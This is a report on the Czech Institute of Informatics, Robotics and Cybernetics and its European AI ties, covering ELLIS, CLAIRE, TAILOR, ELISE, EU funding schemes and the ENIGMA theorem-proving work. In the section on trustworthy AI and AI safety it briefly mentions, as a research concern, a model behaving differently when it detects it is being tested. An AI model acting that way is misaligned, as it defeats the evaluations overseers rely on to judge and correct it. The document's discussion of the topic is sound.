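# The Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics in European AI networks: ELLIS, CLAIRE, TAILOR and EU projects

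## CIIRC and the kinds of European tie it holds

The Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), founded in 2013, is a research institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). Its researchers work on artificial intelligence, robotics, automatic control and computer vision, with applications in industry, energy, cities and health. Since 2019 it has hosted the Czech unit of ELLIS, an association of machine-learning researchers, and an office of CLAIRE, an association for all branches of AI now called CAIRNE. It has also joined research networks funded by EU grants, including TAILOR and ELISE, and it runs Czech parts of EU schemes that help companies test and adopt AI.

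Some of these arrangements pay salaries for years, while others bring no money. Judging what they have done for Czech AI research requires distinguishing between them and remembering that much of the evidence comes from CIIRC, CTU and their partners.

### An institute that lives on grants

The founder, Vladimír Mařík, was head of the Department of Cybernetics at CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering when he proposed the institute to the Czech prime minister in February 2008. According to CIIRC CTU's own chronology, a plan to build the institute with European money failed in 2010, and CTU's rector established it on 1 July 2013. A year later the government decided to pay for the building directly from the state budget.

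According to archiweb's *the building of the CIIRC CTU institute will be officially opened*, the state paid one billion crowns for the building and CTU added about 400 million. Some academics accused the rector of draining the university's reserves to fund it and tried to remove him, but the academic senate, CTU's elected assembly, voted the proposal down. The building opened in May 2017. In June 2018 the next rector dismissed Mařík as director, which the institute's chronology describes as unexpected. Ondřej Velek, the institute's chief administrator since 2013, was acting director by May 2019, when CIIRC CTU (2019) presented his record to the senate. Velek is now director and Mařík scientific director. Eight research departments work under them, and an assembly of leading scientists helps run the institute. Czech Technical University's *Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics*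 describes the assembly as a new model of self-management.

Josef Šivic and Josef Urban also recur in the institute's European dealings. Šivic works on computer vision and directs the ELLIS unit. Urban works on automated reasoning, the use of programs to search for mathematical proofs, and his team won two divisions of the world championship for such programs in 2018. Czech Technical University's *Ten years ago we gambled on AI, Industry 4.0 and multidisciplinarity* (2023) recounts that both returned from abroad, as did the language-model researcher Tomáš Mikolov. In the Czech Ministry of Education's *Evaluation Report for Evaluation of Research Organization* (2025), an international panel praised this recruitment and added that the returning researchers had brought their international scientific connections with them. Some of CIIRC's links abroad would therefore probably exist without a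 network membership, which makes the networks' contribution harder to judge.

In 2023 the institute had more than 300 employees, and CTU described it as "in principle self-financing". Grants provided 72% (roughly CZK 256 million) of its total 2025 budget of about CZK 355 million, according to CIIRC CTU's *CIIRC staff meeting* (2026). Its project office was then administering 33 national and 36 European projects.

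The evaluation panel gave CIIRC the top grade but was uneasy about its dependence on contracts. It put the university's own support at 4%, called that too low, and urged CTU to pay more so that researchers could think about fundamental problems. According to the management, the evaluation also found that basic research had not kept pace with applied work, and that the institute was not yet known worldwide for a particular technology. The grants that come with European ties therefore fund a large part of CIIRC's salaries, but they may also pull its work towards the topics set by funding calls.

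### Which part of CTU holds the tie

CIIRC has no legal personality of its own, so CTU signs the grant agreements for the work CIIRC does. Project descriptions usually name both. For example, Technický týdeník's *Na ČVUT startuje Národní centrum umělé inteligence* names CTU, "specifically" CIIRC, as coordinator of the new Czech national centre for AI, a purely national project with 36 partners.

The qualification is necessary because CTU has a second large group of AI researchers in its Faculty of Electrical Engineering, a separate part of the university with its own dean and European projects. Michal Pěchouček, whom the senate elected as CTU's rector for a term starting in February 2026, founded the university's AI centre there, according to CzechTrade's *Czech AI Expert Elected as Rector of Czech Technical University* (2025). Czech Technical University's *Annual Activity Report 2023* (2024)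 lists that centre's work in CoDiet, a Horizon Europe project on diet and disease. It also describes the Research Center for Informatics, a five-year, CZK 580 million project. Teams from the faculty and two other CTU faculties continue to develop the project's equipment, which includes a supercomputer for AI. A European record that names "CTU" as a partner in an AI project may therefore not concern CIIRC, and a count of CTU's grants would overstate what the institute has won.

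CIIRC and the Faculty of Electrical Engineering are less clearly separated in daily work. According to CIIRC's description of itself, its researchers supervise more than 100 doctoral students enrolled at various faculties and universities, and the institute has been a doctoral training centre of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering since 2024. A joint team from the two came second in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge in 2025. It would be hard to credit such a result to either one alone, and harder still to credit it to a particular European network.

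### Four kinds of tie

At the institute's tenth anniversary, Mařík listed seven European bodies: TAILOR, ELISE, VISION, euROBIN, CLAIRE, ELLIS and ADRA, an association for AI, data and robotics. The list includes both associations and grants but leaves out the schemes for companies.

**Membership of a research association.** CIIRC CTU has this kind of tie with ELLIS and CLAIRE. ELLIS admits a unit after a scientific review, and the unit brings its own funding. CLAIRE is far broader, with a membership network of more than 370 research groups and institutions. Neither membership is a grant or has a fixed end. CIIRC CTU dates its involvement in CLAIRE from February 2019 and in ELLIS from December 2019. Membership mostly requires people's time. Šivic sits on the ELLIS board and three of its committees, the unit has a coordinator, and the CLAIRE office has a head. In return, the institute gains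 standing and contacts, which are difficult to measure.

In a **grant-funded network of excellence**, research institutions apply together for EU money to do joint research, exchange staff and train young researchers. The European Commission selects the winners through a competitive call, with outside experts judging the proposals. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* summarises the 2020 call, which offered research grants for the networks and a support grant to foster exchange between them. VISION was the support project, although Mařík counted it among the networks. Once CTU signs the grant agreement, CIIRC must carry out the tasks in it and submit reports and accounts. Funding ends with the term, usually after three or four years, and the partners need a new grant to continue at the same scale.

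**A service scheme for companies.** The EU supports three relevant types of scheme. A European Digital Innovation Hub (EDIH) helps smaller firms and public bodies adopt digital technology. A testing and experimentation facility (TEF) lets developers try AI products under realistic conditions before they sell them. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer for AI with expert services for its users. European bodies choose the projects through calls, but national authorities have a strong influence because they must provide part of the funding. The current grants for the hub and the AI Factory run for three years each, while AI-MATTERS, the institute's testing project, runs for six years according to CIIRC. In return, the institute must provide services such as advice, training and access to equipment. A hub can do its job well without producing any scientific papers, so it should not be judged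 by its research output.

**A grant to one researcher.** The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for basic research, judges a proposal from one named scientist on its scientific merit. Šivic holds one of its Advanced Grants for FRONTIER, a project on AI models for machines that perceive and act in the physical world, from January 2024 to December 2028. The EU funds the project, and the host institution must give the researcher a post and the freedom to run it. The grant doesn't make CIIRC a member of any network, and the researcher can move it to another host. An ERC grant is good evidence of a scientist's quality, but little evidence of the benefits of belonging to ELLIS or TAILOR. However, the evaluation panel credited ERC programmes with connecting CTU's younger staff to colleagues abroad, so even a grant to one person can have some of the effects expected of networks.

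Some of the institute's projects fall between these kinds. RICAIP, a centre for research on industrial production, links experimental production lines in Prague and Brno with German partners in Saarbrücken. It began with a fixed grant, like a network, but was meant to build a lasting joint centre. ELLIOT, which develops large AI models that handle several types of data, is an ordinary joint research project with a narrower task than a network of excellence.

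### The EU programmes and what they cover

Most of this money comes from two sources. The Horizon programmes, Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), pay for research. The Digital Europe Programme pays for putting digital technology to use, so it funds hubs and testing facilities.

Funding rates differ between schemes, and for an institute with little money of its own, the rate matters as much as the size of the grant. A Horizon research grant often covers all eligible costs, such as researchers' pay and travel. The hub and testing schemes typically cover about half, and the rest has to come from national sources. If a hub's eligible costs are €2 million, the EU pays about €1 million, and Czech sources must provide the other €1 million before the hub can offer companies free or cheap services. Even at the full rate, an institute pays some costs itself, above all the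 cost of writing proposals that fail. CIIRC submitted 23 European proposals in 2025.

Funding described as "national" can also include EU money. CIIRC CTU's *Selected Projects in Implementation* lists two funding sources for AI-MATTERS, the Digital Europe Programme and the Czech National Recovery Plan, and the recovery plan draws largely on EU recovery money. RICAIP had a Horizon 2020 grant and a complementary grant that the Czech education ministry and the EU's structural funds funded jointly. CLARA, a newer centre for brain research with AI, has a similar pair of grants. The full Horizon rate is therefore only a rule of thumb, because a Horizon grant for building a new centre may come with a second, national one, as it did for these two centres.

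A project's funding programme does not determine what kind of tie it is, either. The Czech AI Factory is a service scheme, but it is funded through a Horizon call of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. CIIRC's own texts give different funding sources for the renewed innovation hub. CIIRC CTU (2025), a review of the year, names Horizon Europe, while the project list names the Digital Europe Programme. The project list is almost certainly right, since Digital Europe is the programme that funds the hubs.

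### Trustworthy AI and AI safety

Mařík said the institute belongs to these networks because it wants to develop AI on ethical principles "as defined in the EU". He presumably meant the definition of trustworthy AI that a Commission-appointed expert group set out in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially. Each of the three is necessary but not sufficient alone, according to the guidelines' text as reproduced by The IT Law Wiki.

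The experts turned this into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, they added a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI. The TAILOR network used the guidelines as a starting point, and its handbook entry on them, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, calls them influential.

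AI safety research overlaps with part of this list. The field studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from capable systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Its researchers also care about human oversight, reliable behaviour under unusual conditions, and being able to inspect how a system reached a decision. But privacy, discrimination and environmental impact take up much of the guidelines and are marginal to most safety work. The guidelines also do not single out the questions that occupy safety researchers most, such as whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Even on oversight, a developer can meet the requirement if a person is able to stop the system, while a safety researcher would want to know whether that person would notice in time that it needed stopping.

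For this reason the word "trustworthy" in a project's title is weak evidence that the project does safety research. One of CIIRC's newest grants, euroFMX, has the word in its full name, next to "Manufacturing-X Competitiveness". A project with this label may bear directly on safety, as research on provably correct software can, or it may concern fair hiring tools or better factories. Telling which requires looking at the project's tasks and results.

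The dates below follow CIIRC's own lists, except for TAILOR and ELISE, which started after the 2020 call.

| Tie | Kind | Years |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE (now CAIRNE), Prague office | Research association | since 2019 |
| ELLIS unit Prague | Research association | since 2019 |
| RICAIP | Joint research centre | 2019–2026 |
| TAILOR | Network of excellence | from 2020, since ended |
| ELISE | Network of excellence | from 2020, since ended |
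| euROBIN | Network of excellence | 2022–2026 |
| AI-MATTERS | Service scheme (TEF) | 2023–2028 |
| ELIAS | Network of excellence | 2023–2027 |
| FRONTIER | Grant to one researcher (ERC) | 2024–2028 |
| ELLIOT | Joint research project | 2025–2029 |
| EDIH CTU, renewed grant | Service scheme (EDIH) | 2026–2028 |
| Czech AI Factory | Service scheme (AI Factory) | 2026–2029 |

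## ELLIS and CLAIRE, the research associations

ELLIS and CLAIRE both began in 2018, when many European AI researchers feared that their best colleagues would leave for better-funded places. CIIRC formed ties with both in 2019.

### How ELLIS chose its first units

In its first call for units, ELLIS (2019) allowed applicants to rely on their existing structures and funding rather than build a new laboratory. By 1 November 2019, they had to submit at most ten pages on their scientists, doctoral students, equipment, industry links and diversity plans. The host institution and its funders had to sign an agreement for at least five years. A committee of ELLIS Fellows, senior researchers whom the association admits individually, judged the proposals. Each scientist in a unit also had to pass a separate assessment, based on evidence such as regular publication at the leading conferences.

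ELLIS received 28 proposals from 13 countries and announced in December that it had admitted 17 of them, in ten European countries and Israel (ELLIS, 2019). Every reviewer came from a different country than the unit under review. This rule is particularly useful in a country as small as the Czech Republic, where the leading machine-learning researchers are likely to know one another. Reviewers could still know the applicants, however, because they belonged to the same association, and Šivic already sat on its board.

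An admission rate of 61% is high by the standards of research grants. The rate was not final, because ELLIS was still considering other proposals, including one from Cambridge. By September 2020, ELLIS had 30 units. But few groups would have applied without a strong record. The 17 units had more than 35 ERC grants between them, and two of the five Prague scientists, Šivic and Urban, had each won one.

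Each ELLIS unit had to show at least €1.5 million a year of local funding for at least five years. At least €500,000 a year had to cover the salaries of its senior scientists, and the other €1 million could include money from companies and funding agencies. ELLIS expected each unit to spend a fifth of the total, €300,000 a year, on the network's coordinators, visitors, events and doctoral students, and the rest on its own research.

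Units had to commit this money themselves, as ELLIS provided none of it. At the minimum rate, 17 units would have pledged €127.5 million, and ELLIS put the actual figure well above €200 million. But units could count funding they already had, so the pledges are a poor measure of how much new money went into European AI.

### Who paid Prague's share

In September 2020, heads of the host institutions endorsed ELLIS's *Declaration*, which restated the funding rule. Mařík and Velek signed for CIIRC. When ELLIS and CIIRC announced the Prague unit, neither named its funder.

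Prague's share most likely came from grants that CIIRC had won two years earlier. Šivic and Doležalová (2018), in *Učíme roboty vidět*, reported that three of the institute's projects won funding in a 2017 Czech call for excellent research teams. Šivic, Urban and the roboticist Robert Babuška led one each, and together they received almost CZK 400 million for about six years. That was roughly €2.5 million a year at the exchange rate of the time, well above what ELLIS required. Šivic's project received CZK 122.6 million from the EU's structural funds through the Czech education ministry, according to CIIRC CTU's *Intelligent Machine Perception*. If these grants did make up Prague's share, much of the "local" contribution was EU money that the ministry distributed.

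They cannot have covered the whole five-year term, because Šivic's and Babuška's projects both ended in June 2023, about 18 months before it was up. Other grants must have filled the gap, and Šivic's ERC grant, which started in January 2024, is a likely one. ELLIS Unit Prague also reported a private grant to Mikolov from the company GoodAI in October 2020.

It is less clear how the Prague unit found €300,000 a year for the network, since a structural-fund grant has to be spent according to its own project plan. Šivic's plan included regular visits between Prague and Paris and posts for young researchers, and the unit may have counted these toward that sum.

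### What the unit caused and what it recognised

CIIRC CTU's *The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) establishes ELLIS units* introduced five founding scientists. Šivic had come from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Urban and Babuška had come from the Netherlands. All three came under the call for excellent teams. Tomáš Pajdla already led a group at CIIRC that applies algebra and geometry to computer vision. Mikolov had worked at Google and Facebook and was about to join the institute.

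CIIRC had recruited the founders of its ELLIS unit before ELLIS admitted the unit. In the summer of 2018, months before ELLIS formally existed, Šivic said he had come to Prague because he could build a team across computer vision, machine learning and robotics, he wanted to strengthen Czech science, and his family had ties to the city. By then his team had hired young researchers from abroad and was working with Inria, ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind. Through the link with Inria, CIIRC had also been invited to become one of seven partner institutions of PRAIRIE, a new AI institute in Paris.

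These foreign contacts can't be credited to ELLIS. Šivic's 2017 project was explicitly meant to help the team win more European funding, ERC grants in particular, and it is at least as plausible an explanation as ELLIS for the ERC Advanced Grant he won in 2023. Šivic called the unit's selection "a recognition of our work", and for the unit's first years this seems more accurate than treating ELLIS as the source of its contacts and grants.

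### Students, exchanges and workshops

The ELLIS PhD programme gives a doctoral student access to researchers in other countries, usually through a second supervisor and a stay abroad. ELLIS Unit Prague's *Principal Investigators* lists five such students and two postdoctoral researchers. The ELLIS profile *Anton Bushuiev* describes a sixth student, who works at CIIRC on machine learning for protein design until September 2027.

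Four of the six students belong to the Prague unit. Torsten Sattler, a computer-vision researcher who joined the unit after its founding, co-supervises the other two, whose main supervisors are in Turin and Tübingen. Three students went on six-month exchanges between December 2022 and August 2024, and a fourth began an open-ended one in February 2024. One of the postdocs, Erik Derner, worked mainly with the ELLIS unit in Alicante on making language models safer and more reliable, with a case study on Valencian. He had two exchange stays of about six weeks.

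These numbers are small for an institute whose researchers supervise more than 100 doctoral students. Two of the eight people also started before ELLIS admitted Prague, a postdoc in April 2019 and a doctoral student that October. Still, the joint supervision is the clearest example of something the network organised. Pajdla and Sattler each shared a student with ETH Zürich, and both students had a half-year exchange. CIIRC's earlier contacts with Zürich might have led to a similar arrangement, but the programme made it regular, with named supervisors and fixed dates.

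The unit's events are harder to assess. ELLIS Unit Prague announced two ELLIS workshops, one on 3D computer vision and robotics in May 2024 and one on language processing and speech recognition in March 2025. It also held a session of short talks in December 2024. Only two of the twelve most recent entries in its *News & Events*, dated from September 2024 to February 2026, concern ELLIS events. The rest report awards, grants, lectures, projects and a visit from Japan, most of which would have happened without the unit. Some events had many organisers. According to ELLIS Unit Prague, a Czech-French workshop on AI had six: CIIRC, Inria, the Czech foreign ministry, the French embassy, and the EU-funded projects ELISE and VISION.

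Prague also sponsored the first ELLIS associate unit, at the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv. ELLIS created this category for promising laboratories in countries without a full unit, and each associate unit needs an existing unit to connect it to the network. ELLIS Unit Prague's *New Associate Unit Lviv in Ukraine becomes part of the ELLIS network* explains that Prague took this role because the two already had joint research and student exchanges.

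Membership can also lead to grants. CTU was one of fifteen ELLIS-affiliated institutions that joined ELSA, an EU-funded network for safe and secure AI, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Expands*.

Šivic has considerable influence in the association. He sits on its board and on its committees for doctoral training, sites and membership, according to CIIRC CTU's *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems*. By April 2026 he was also leading the committee that handles units across the network. He was already on the board when Prague became a unit, so at least that seat did not result from its admission.

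### From Prague to Czechia

A unit has to apply again after five years. ELLIS (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had renewed 25 units. It judged each unit on six criteria: its achievements and plans, the size and quality of its research team, its participation in the doctoral programme, its gender balance, its work for the association as a whole, and the research it had produced jointly with scientists at other ELLIS sites.

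Joint research is the closest measure of what membership adds, because a group can be large and excellent without working with another unit. ELLIS did not say how many units applied, so the number of renewals does not show how strict the test was.

ELLIS had also changed its rules for new units. In its call of May 2025, ELLIS (2025) kept the minimum budget of €1.5 million a year but no longer listed the €300,000 for network activities. Instead, it asked for a membership fee of €20,000 a year and time to review other people's proposals. A unit now needed at least five research leaders, each of whom should supervise or co-supervise an ELLIS doctoral student. Neither Urban nor Mikolov appears as a supervisor in Prague's list, though the list is incomplete. No gender could make up more than 85% of a unit's Fellows and Scholars (a more junior rank). All six Fellows whom CIIRC listed for Prague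 are men, so the old unit did not meet this requirement.

The same call dropped the rule that a unit must be based in one city and encouraged existing units to grow. In May 2026 ELLIS announced that the Prague unit had become ELLIS Unit Czechia and that Copenhagen's had become a unit for Denmark. ELLIS's *Unit Czechia* lists the Czech Academy of Sciences, Charles University, Masaryk University, Brno University of Technology, CTU and CIIRC as participants. The separate entries for CTU and CIIRC suggest that CTU researchers outside CIIRC can now take part. Šivic remains director, and both coordinators work at CTU.

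The research agenda has grown with the membership and now includes language and speech processing, cybersecurity, game theory, trustworthy AI and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. Some of the partnerships with new members predate the unit. Brno University of Technology, for instance, says it had been a partner in Babuška's project since 2017.

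The expansion is weaker evidence of scientific quality than the 2019 admission. ELLIS has a short procedure for units that grow from a city to a country. The unit must describe its aims and new organisation and provide letters of support, but the section on the team's excellence is optional. The units committee aims to answer within one or two months. Šivic leads that committee, but ELLIS allows only people from other countries to handle a unit proposal, which would exclude him from a Czech case.

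The change means that CIIRC now shares a distinction it used to hold alone in the country. However, a national unit can bring Czech groups together around a common doctoral programme, which a single institute could not do, and the partners can split the fee.

### The CLAIRE office

CIIRC takes part in CLAIRE through an office rather than a reviewed research group. The office opened in February 2019 as one of the association's first, and CLAIRE credits Urban with the initiative. Anna Tahovská heads it, and Urban represents it in CLAIRE's wider leadership team. The office serves as the contact point for the Czech Republic and the rest of Central and Eastern Europe, helps manage European grants in which CLAIRE takes part, and contributes to the association's strategy.

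CIIRC CTU's *Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe* presents the office's most tangible output, a modest set of five factsheets in Czech on questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and how far people can trust AI. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society, a Flemish organisation, wrote the originals. The factsheets may be useful to Czech readers, but as public education rather than research. The office's work as a regional contact point could matter more, but CIIRC gives no figures for enquiries answered or partnerships arranged.

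The Czech membership roughly indicates the office's reach. CAIRNE lists CIIRC, Urban's own group there, and research groups from Charles University, Brno University of Technology and two institutes of the Academy of Sciences. Its industry network includes two Czech companies, CertiCon and TRIX Connections. When the three research institutions outside CIIRC joined ELLIS Unit Czechia in 2026, CLAIRE had already brought them into one European association with CIIRC. It is not known whether this helped bring about the national unit.

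CAIRNE explains that it had used the acronym "CLAIRE" for five years when it learned that someone held a trademark on it, and its lawyers advised a new one. The association kept its full name and aims. It now counts more than 500 research groups and institutions in 39 countries, up from the 370 still listed on CIIRC's page.

### One field or all of AI

The two associations disagree about how much of AI a European effort should cover. ELLIS concentrates on machine learning, in which programs learn from data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for this focus in the association's 2019 announcement. He said that deep learning was behind the striking progress in AI, that American companies were investing billions in it, and that Europe would have to concentrate its own large investments there to keep up.

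CLAIRE's *FAQ* states that AI is more than machine learning. Its main example is automated reasoning, Urban's field, which helps engineers build complex software and hardware, including the chips that run machine learning, without errors. CLAIRE expects the next advance to come from combining learning with reasoning, and regards the combination as a basis for safe and trustworthy systems. It argues that Europe is strong in both, so a European programme should support both.

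Hinton's advice has held up well, since deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since 2019. This does not refute CLAIRE's argument, which was about what learning could achieve together with other methods. CIIRC did not have to choose between the two associations. Urban, who brought CLAIRE to Prague, is also an ELLIS Fellow, and the new Czech unit has formal methods on its agenda.

The two differ more in whom they admit. ELLIS wants a limited number of strong sites, and in its 2021 call it named the excellence of the team as the most important criterion. The case for selection is that good researchers attract others, and that a group needs a certain size before it can compete internationally. CLAIRE invited anyone to sign its appeal, including people with no expertise in AI and people outside Europe, because it wanted to show politicians how much support the cause had. Selection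 can leave weaker regions further behind, though the associate units are meant to reduce this effect. With CLAIRE's open approach, a signature or an entry in a large directory is little evidence of the quality of anyone's research.

ELLIS and CLAIRE have cooperated more than they have competed. CLAIRE acknowledges that the earlier appeal for ELLIS inspired its own, and I/O Magazine (2018) reported that each endorsed the other's proposals as complementary. In 2021 they shared a German AI prize worth €100,000. Holger Hoos, CLAIRE's chair, said that many ELLIS colleagues also had ties to CLAIRE (Leiden University, *CLAIRE wins prestigious Artificial Intelligence prize*, 2021).

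Both also want a large permanent institution. ELLIS took the European Molecular Biology Laboratory as its model and is building a set of institutes, each at the centre of a local group of researchers and companies. The first opened in Tübingen in 2023. CLAIRE called for a network of centres around one central facility, modelled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN.

That demand has been CAIRNE's most visible recent cause. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens responded in *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint that circulated in February 2026. They argued that the Commission had only borrowed the name for a group of supercomputers and a bundle of funding calls. In their view, CERN works because a treaty between states gives it stable public money and independence,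 and because it gathers people in one place. They added that its scientists later take what they have learned home. That last point is probably the strongest for a smaller country such as the Czech Republic, because a central laboratory whose staff did not return would add to the loss of talent that both associations set out to stop.

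## TAILOR and the other research networks paid by EU grants

In March 2020, groups from ELLIS and CLAIRE, neither of which pays its members, won EU grants for joint research. CIIRC took part in three of the five winning projects.

The money came from ICT-48, a Horizon 2020 call. The European Commission planned to give up to four networks of AI research centres about €12 million each, and to spend about €2 million on a project to coordinate them. Under the call, each network had to choose a major scientific challenge, agree on a common research agenda, organise exchanges and create doctoral programmes with industry. It could pass up to a fifth of its grant to outside groups.

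The German research centre DFKI announced the results in *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"* (2020). CLAIRE members coordinated four of the projects: the networks TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media, and the coordinating project VISION. The remaining network, ELISE, grew out of ELLIS, but CLAIRE counted 12 of its own members among ELISE's 23 partners.

CIIRC joined TAILOR, ELISE and VISION, while Charles University and Brno University of Technology joined HumanE-AI-Net. Czech groups therefore took part in at least four of the five projects, but coordinated none. Most of these memberships were in very large consortia. HumanE-AI-Net had 53 partners sharing a grant of almost €12 million, and according to Brno University of Technology, the leaders of the project's two Czech teams valued the contacts and prestige more than the money.

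### What the grants were worth to CIIRC

| Project | Total budget | CIIRC's part | CIIRC's percentage | Average per partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | €12 million | €103,195 | 0.9% | about €218,000 |
| ELISE | €11.98 million | €1.1 million | 9% | about €521,000 |
| VISION | €2 million | €261,250 | 13% | about €222,000 |

CIIRC received less than half the average partner's share of the grant in TAILOR, slightly more than the average in VISION, and about twice the average in ELISE, where it ran one of the main activities. Part of the ELISE money probably went to travelling researchers rather than CIIRC's own staff, because partners who organised an exchange or workshop also reimbursed travel costs.

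All three projects ran for four years, from September 2020 to 31 August 2024, although CIIRC's pages give August 2023 as the end. Together, the three grants brought CIIRC about €366,000 a year, less than 4% of the CZK 256 million in grants in the institute's 2025 budget. Šivic's 2017 structural-fund project was worth about three times as much as the three grants combined. TAILOR brought in roughly €26,000 a year, enough to pay for some of one researcher's time.

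### TAILOR's case for combining methods

TAILOR set out to provide the scientific basis for trustworthy AI. Its central claim was that this requires combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. CIIRC CTU's *TAILOR* calls their integration "the only way". KU Leuven's *TAILOR* explains that learning here means all of machine learning, from deep neural networks to decision trees. Optimisation searches for the best solution under given constraints, such as a timetable without clashes. Reasoning derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

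The CORDIS project database entry *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* attributes part of the distrust in AI to the wide use of "black-box" methods that rely only on data. A radiologist can't follow how such a system reached a diagnosis. If the system also reasoned from explicit rules, people could inspect its steps or check its answer against what they already know. But researchers in learning, optimisation and reasoning had mostly worked apart, according to the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) page *TAILOR*. This was the argument for a network, and it closely resembles CLAIRE's argument that AI is more than machine learning. ZHAW calls TAILOR a "brainchild" of CLAIRE.

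The word "only" makes the claim very strong, and TAILOR assumed it was true from the start. To test it, the network would have had to compare the reliability of combined systems and purely learned ones on the same tasks.

The network divided its work into five basic research programmes, which followed a shared roadmap for 2022 to 2030. It published a handbook of technical terms for students and specialists. Francesca Pratesi, who worked on the handbook, says in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* that the field lacked common definitions of terms such as fairness and explainability.

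TAILOR's exchange scheme, the *Connectivity Fund*, was open to AI researchers across Europe. It offered research visits of one to twelve months and support for workshops. According to the European Commission's *Call for applications*, every visit had to be between a TAILOR laboratory and one outside the network, in either direction. The last deadline was in April 2024.

By February 2022, 18 months after it started, TAILOR had 54 partners in 20 countries, and about 100 other laboratories had joined the wider network. The partners had produced more than 100 scientific articles, over half of them "A-level" by the project's own count. More than 14 articles had authors from at least two partners. If the true figures were close to these minimums, only about one article in seven came from collaboration between partners, which is low for a network meant to make groups work together. The pandemic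 explains some of this, since the project held no in-person meetings in those 18 months.

### How Urban's team taught a program to search for proofs

Urban led CIIRC's part of TAILOR, but the institute's page on the project doesn't name a task or deliverable for his group. The group's contribution is easier to find in the acknowledgements of papers. One of these, *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský et al., 2023), also shows how learning and reasoning can work together. Urban is among its nine authors, six of whom worked at CTU.

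The team wanted a computer to prove theorems from the Mizar library without human help. Mizar is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The version of the library the team used holds about 58,000 theorems and lemmas.

The main program, E, proves a theorem by contradiction. It assumes that the theorem is false and turns this assumption, together with known facts, into short logical statements called clauses. E keeps processed clauses in one pile and waiting clauses in another. At each step it takes a waiting clause, combines it with the processed ones and adds the resulting clauses to the waiting pile. The proof ends when E derives a contradiction.

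E's success depends heavily on which clause it processes next, because the set of waiting clauses grows quickly and most of them don't contribute to a proof. The search for one proof about rational numbers generated about 400,000 clauses and went through the main loop 4,883 times. The finished proof had 359 steps.

ENIGMA, the team's extension of E, learns to make this choice from proofs E has already found. The clauses E selected and used in a proof become good examples, and those it selected but did not need become bad ones. A machine-learning model trained on these examples scores the waiting clauses. E takes about half of its clauses from the model's ranking and the rest by its usual rules, which worked better than using either alone. Another model predicts which combinations of clauses will be useless. Since this model can be wrong, ENIGMA stores the rejected results in a "freezer" and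 returns to them if it runs out of other clauses.

The team then repeated the process. Each improved model proved more theorems, and the team added the new proofs to the training data for the next one. After months, the team had trained ENIGMA on more than three million proofs. In one early success, ENIGMA proved that for every natural number there is a larger prime. It started from 328 facts in the library and found the proof in six seconds by constructing the number n! + 1, as many textbooks do.

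When given the facts that the human author had used, the team's many methods together proved 75.5% of the theorems over more than a year of attempts, compared with 56% about ten years earlier. The strongest single method proved 60% in two minutes per theorem. In a harder test, the programs had to find the relevant facts in the library themselves. A combination of methods proved 58.4% of the theorems that the team had kept out of training, taking at most seven minutes per theorem, compared with 40.6% in the earlier evaluation.

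ENIGMA also performed well on unfamiliar mathematics, because its models use the structure of a statement and not the names in it. It proved 5,934 of 13,370 theorems from newer articles, while E by itself proved 3,751.

A year later, Jakubův, Janota and Urban raised the total from 75.5% to 80.7% in *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024). They used a different kind of solver, cvc5, which replaces general statements with specific instances. Another program tried combinations of cvc5's settings, and the best combination it found solved 14% more problems than the best existing one.

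The field has since moved well beyond this benchmark, and ENIGMA's percentages are no longer the best. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that works at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like ENIGMA, it combines learning with exact checking, for which it uses Lean, another language for checkable proofs.

This is good evidence for TAILOR's thesis in mathematics. A bad guess by ENIGMA's model wastes time, but it can't lead to a proof of a false theorem, because every step still has to follow the rules of logic. The argument applies less well to the radiologist's work. There is no complete set of rules for what a tumour looks like on a scan, so a reasoning program has much less to check the learned model against.

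### How much of the work TAILOR paid for

Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues thank eight funding sources. They credit TAILOR only with supporting Urban's work, which was also funded by an ERC grant, a structural-fund project and Amazon. The experiments began in April 2020, five months before TAILOR started. By June, ENIGMA had proved 65.65% of the theorems using facts chosen by humans. Most of the later increase came while TAILOR was running, but the method and the team existed before the project began.

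The group's other papers acknowledge TAILOR in much the same way. *Alien Coding* (2023), which describes a program that teaches itself to write code for number sequences, credits TAILOR with supporting Urban, alongside several other funders. The survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) credits it with supporting Urban and Lasse Blaauwbroek. No result in these papers can be attributed to TAILOR alone. Given its size, the grant most likely paid for a little of Urban's time on research that larger grants had made possible.

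### The exchange programme that CIIRC led

Blaauwbroek also thanks ELISE's exchange programme, which was CIIRC's largest task in any of the three projects. Šivic was responsible for the institute's part. According to ELLIS's *ELISE*, the network had one travel fund for senior researchers and another for doctoral students and postdocs. CIIRC led the programme for senior researchers, which supported short and long visits to other sites in the network. CIIRC also helped with ELISE's calls for small companies, according to CIIRC CTU's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*.

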